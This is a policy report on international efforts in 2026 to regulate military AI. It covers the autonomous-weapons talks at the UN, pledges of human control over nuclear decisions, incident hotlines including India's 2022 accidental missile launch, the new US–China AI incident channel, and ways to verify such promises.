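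Expert talks before the November 2026 review conference produced agreement on elements of a possible instrument but left its legal status open, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to develop an instrument within two years and to recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

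About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a protocol. The General Assembly can vote by majority, but its resolutions on these weapons are not binding. It passed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025) by 164 votes to 6 in December 2025, and 163 states backed a new resolution in committee in October 2026 (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

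The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Both readings are reasonable. The mandate goes further than the earlier one, which only required the experts to formulate elements, but the states most likely to use such weapons have kept their veto.

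The definition of an autonomous weapon matters as much as the legal form. India, Japan and Singapore want the text to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets on their own. Most other states consider identification part of selection and fear that listing it separately would exclude too many weapons. Under either definition, a missile that flies to coordinates chosen by humans is not an autonomous weapon, so even a strict treaty would not have applied to the Minab strike.

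Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the CCW talks tend to leave out text-generating AI because it is not obviously a weapon, although it can influence a conflict. The chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo is a good example.

Within its scope, a protocol could do most about model errors. The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which might cover a weapon that fails whenever it snows. But only the state that owns the weapon would have the test results. Negotiators have also converged on the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argue that the laws of war already imply a requirement for such control, while the United States treats it as useful guidance. Human control would not help much if a false signal had also deceived the person exercising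 it.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official wording covered only that decision, so either country could let AI interpret its missile-warning data and still honour the statement, as long as a person decided whether to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the agreement more broadly, as one to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

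An earlier pledge, made by Britain, France and the United States in 2022, is worded more broadly. It promises human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" plausibly includes missile warning. If so, the pledge would still allow AI to analyse satellite data, but an officer would have to take part in the assessment.

In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. Mexico had proposed the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Three of the six had made the 2022 pledge, so they are unlikely to have objected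 to human control itself. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

Later meetings have not closed that divide. The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without consensus in May 2026 (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). In October, India told the UN that humans should decide on nuclear use (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). In December, at a conference on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, 75 states called for full human control, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended (ETV Bharat).

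The newest understanding goes beyond nuclear weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement from Bessent, so both are American accounts. In one, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" starts without a human. The first would cover a ship's automatic defence against an incoming missile, but the second probably would not.

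The table summarises how far each text reaches.

| Text | Status | Main opponents or absentees | Errors it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU rules on interference | Binding, with a military exception | Few object to the rules, but some states ignore them | Satellite-signal errors |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Voluntary | China, Russia and India have not endorsed it | Model errors, some tampering |
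| REAIM document, 2026 | Voluntary | China and the United States did not sign | Mainly model errors |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Not binding | Russia, United States | None directly: it led to talks |
| CCW mandate, 2026 | Two years of work, legal form open | Israel, Russia and the United States oppose binding rules | Model errors in autonomous weapons |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Political promise | Covers only two countries | None at the source: a human may notice a false warning |
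| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | Not binding | Six nuclear-armed states | None at the source: a human may notice a false warning |

None of these texts specifically covers an outdated target database. The closest rule is in the laws of war, which require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Outsiders can partly judge compliance after a strike, because they can see what the building looked like from above. The UN mission on Minab did this without access to the American database.

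### What India said after its missile landed

When a state cannot prevent an error, it can at least warn others quickly. India's accidental missile launch of 9 March 2022 is a good test of this because the missile flew for only about seven minutes before landing near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. Pakistan's military described the flight publicly the next day and asked India for an explanation. On 11 March, India's defence ministry said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the accidental firing, which it called deeply regrettable.

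A hotline connects the two armies' heads of operations. According to a Bloomberg report from that month citing unnamed sources, India did not use it, and Pakistan prepared a similar missile but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong. Pakistani officials also asked why India had not informed them at once.

No agreement clearly required India to tell Pakistan about the accidental launch. A 2005 agreement between the two countries covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, but this was a cruise missile. A 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, but the missile carried no warhead. India also changed its explanation, and in August 2022 its air force blamed officers for not following procedures. India could have avoided changing its account by reporting only the event at first. A useful first message would say that a missile had been launched by mistake, that it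 was unarmed, roughly where it was heading and that no others would follow. India could say all of this without knowing the cause or revealing how the weapon works.

The timing of such a message also affects how credible it is. Suppose Pakistan considers an accident and an attack equally likely. A state that fired by accident manages to warn before impact half the time, while a deliberate attacker does so only 5% of the time, because a warning helps the defenders. After an early warning, the odds of an accident are

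0.50 / 0.05 = 10 to 1,

or about 91%. An apology two days later says much less about intent. Attackers could learn to exploit early warnings, for example by announcing an accident to delay the response to a larger attack. A state that receives a warning should therefore keep its defences ready while it checks.

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a broader duty to notify each other than India and Pakistan have. Each had to tell the other immediately about an accident that could lead to a nuclear explosion. Each also had to give immediate notice if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement therefore covered sensor errors and satellite-signal errors even before anyone knew the cause.

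A notification also has to reach the right person. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the operators. Russia and the United States later agreed to share warning data at a joint centre in Moscow and signed a memorandum in 2000, but the centre never opened.

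### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The idea of an emergency line for AI between Washington and Beijing dates from talks in California in 2023. American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland the following year, but the Chinese side dismissed the American concerns as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to participants who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that China tends to see American proposals for limits as a trap.

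The United States and China announced a channel in September 2026, after a summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House describing a channel for "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese government describing one for "AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments also set up a regular dialogue, which was due to meet by November.

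Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

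It is also unclear whether the channel would cover military errors. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to deal with AI agents that break into websites, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China, says both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

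The false report about the Chinese ship shows how difficult it would be to set a threshold for when one state must call another. US officials stopped the boarding, so nobody was hurt and a threshold based on harm would not have required a call. Telling China anyway would have revealed a weakness in American intelligence and an embarrassing plan. But if the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have needed an explanation within minutes, and the office giving it might not yet have known about the chatbot.

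A line also helps only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first crisis. Regular test messages would help build that habit and show whether a warning sent at 3 a.m. reaches an officer who can act on it. The new channel would probably work best if it connected to existing military lines, because an alert about a stray drone should not have to pass through an office for commercial AI.

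### Can anyone verify these promises?

Hotlines and notifications are confidence-building measures. Shoker and colleagues list others for advanced AI, such as sharing reports of incidents, publishing descriptions of a model's limits, and holding joint exercises. They argue that such measures can start small and that states can change or drop them more easily than a treaty. A state can therefore also drop them in a crisis, when they would be most useful.

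A serious objection to sharing information about errors is that it can reveal weaknesses. Shoker and colleagues reply that safety research and performance research are largely separate, so developers can share safety research without sharing performance research. This argument is stronger for companies than for armed forces, whose enemies could exploit what they learn. Two militaries could still share test methods without sharing results. For instance, both could promise to test any AI used in missile warning with a simulated mass attack like the one that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979. They could also play through a fictional incident with a stray drone, which would show each side how the other interprets accidents without revealing how its software works.

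Cryptography could make some claims of accident easier to check. Suppose a military records a million decisions in a day. Software calculates a digital fingerprint of each record, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one is left. That takes 20 rounds, because

2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

The military sends the last fingerprint to a rival or a neutral office every day. After an accident, it reveals only the relevant record and 20 of the intermediate fingerprints, so all the other records stay secret. The recipient repeats the calculation. If the result matches the fingerprint it received, nobody has changed the record since the day that fingerprint was sent.

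Sealed records would help against a cover story invented after the event, but they do not prove that a record was true when the military wrote it. A state that planned an attack could enter a fake misidentification on the morning of the attack. Revealing the one record might also show what a sensor can detect.

Promises of human control are even harder to verify. A drone looks the same whether or not a person approved its attack, and its owner can remove the approval step with a software update after inspectors have left. An opponent may get some evidence in combat, but too late to prevent a breach. If a drone keeps choosing new targets after jamming has cut its radio link, it is probably operating without human control.

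Fujimoto and Benz see further obstacles to a treaty. Private companies lead AI development, advances can come from small laboratories, and the technology may change during long negotiations. They suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that confidence-building measures are more realistic for now. Nuclear arms control is also in a poor state. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

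Rules about visible conduct avoid some of these problems. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep clear of each other and not simulate attacks. Each navy could see whether the other complied. The researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles. It might, for example, require uncrewed boats to stay 500 metres away from foreign warships.

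Under such a rule, the owner of a boat that came within 200 metres would have to withdraw it and explain, whatever the cause, including a model error, a backdoor, an old chart or a false GPS signal. The other side could demand a withdrawal without inspecting the software or deciding whether the approach was deliberate. The two sides might still disagree about the distance if someone was spoofing one side's GPS, so both would need radar measurements. In a war, neither side would keep its distance, so rules like this could help mainly in tense peacetime encounters.
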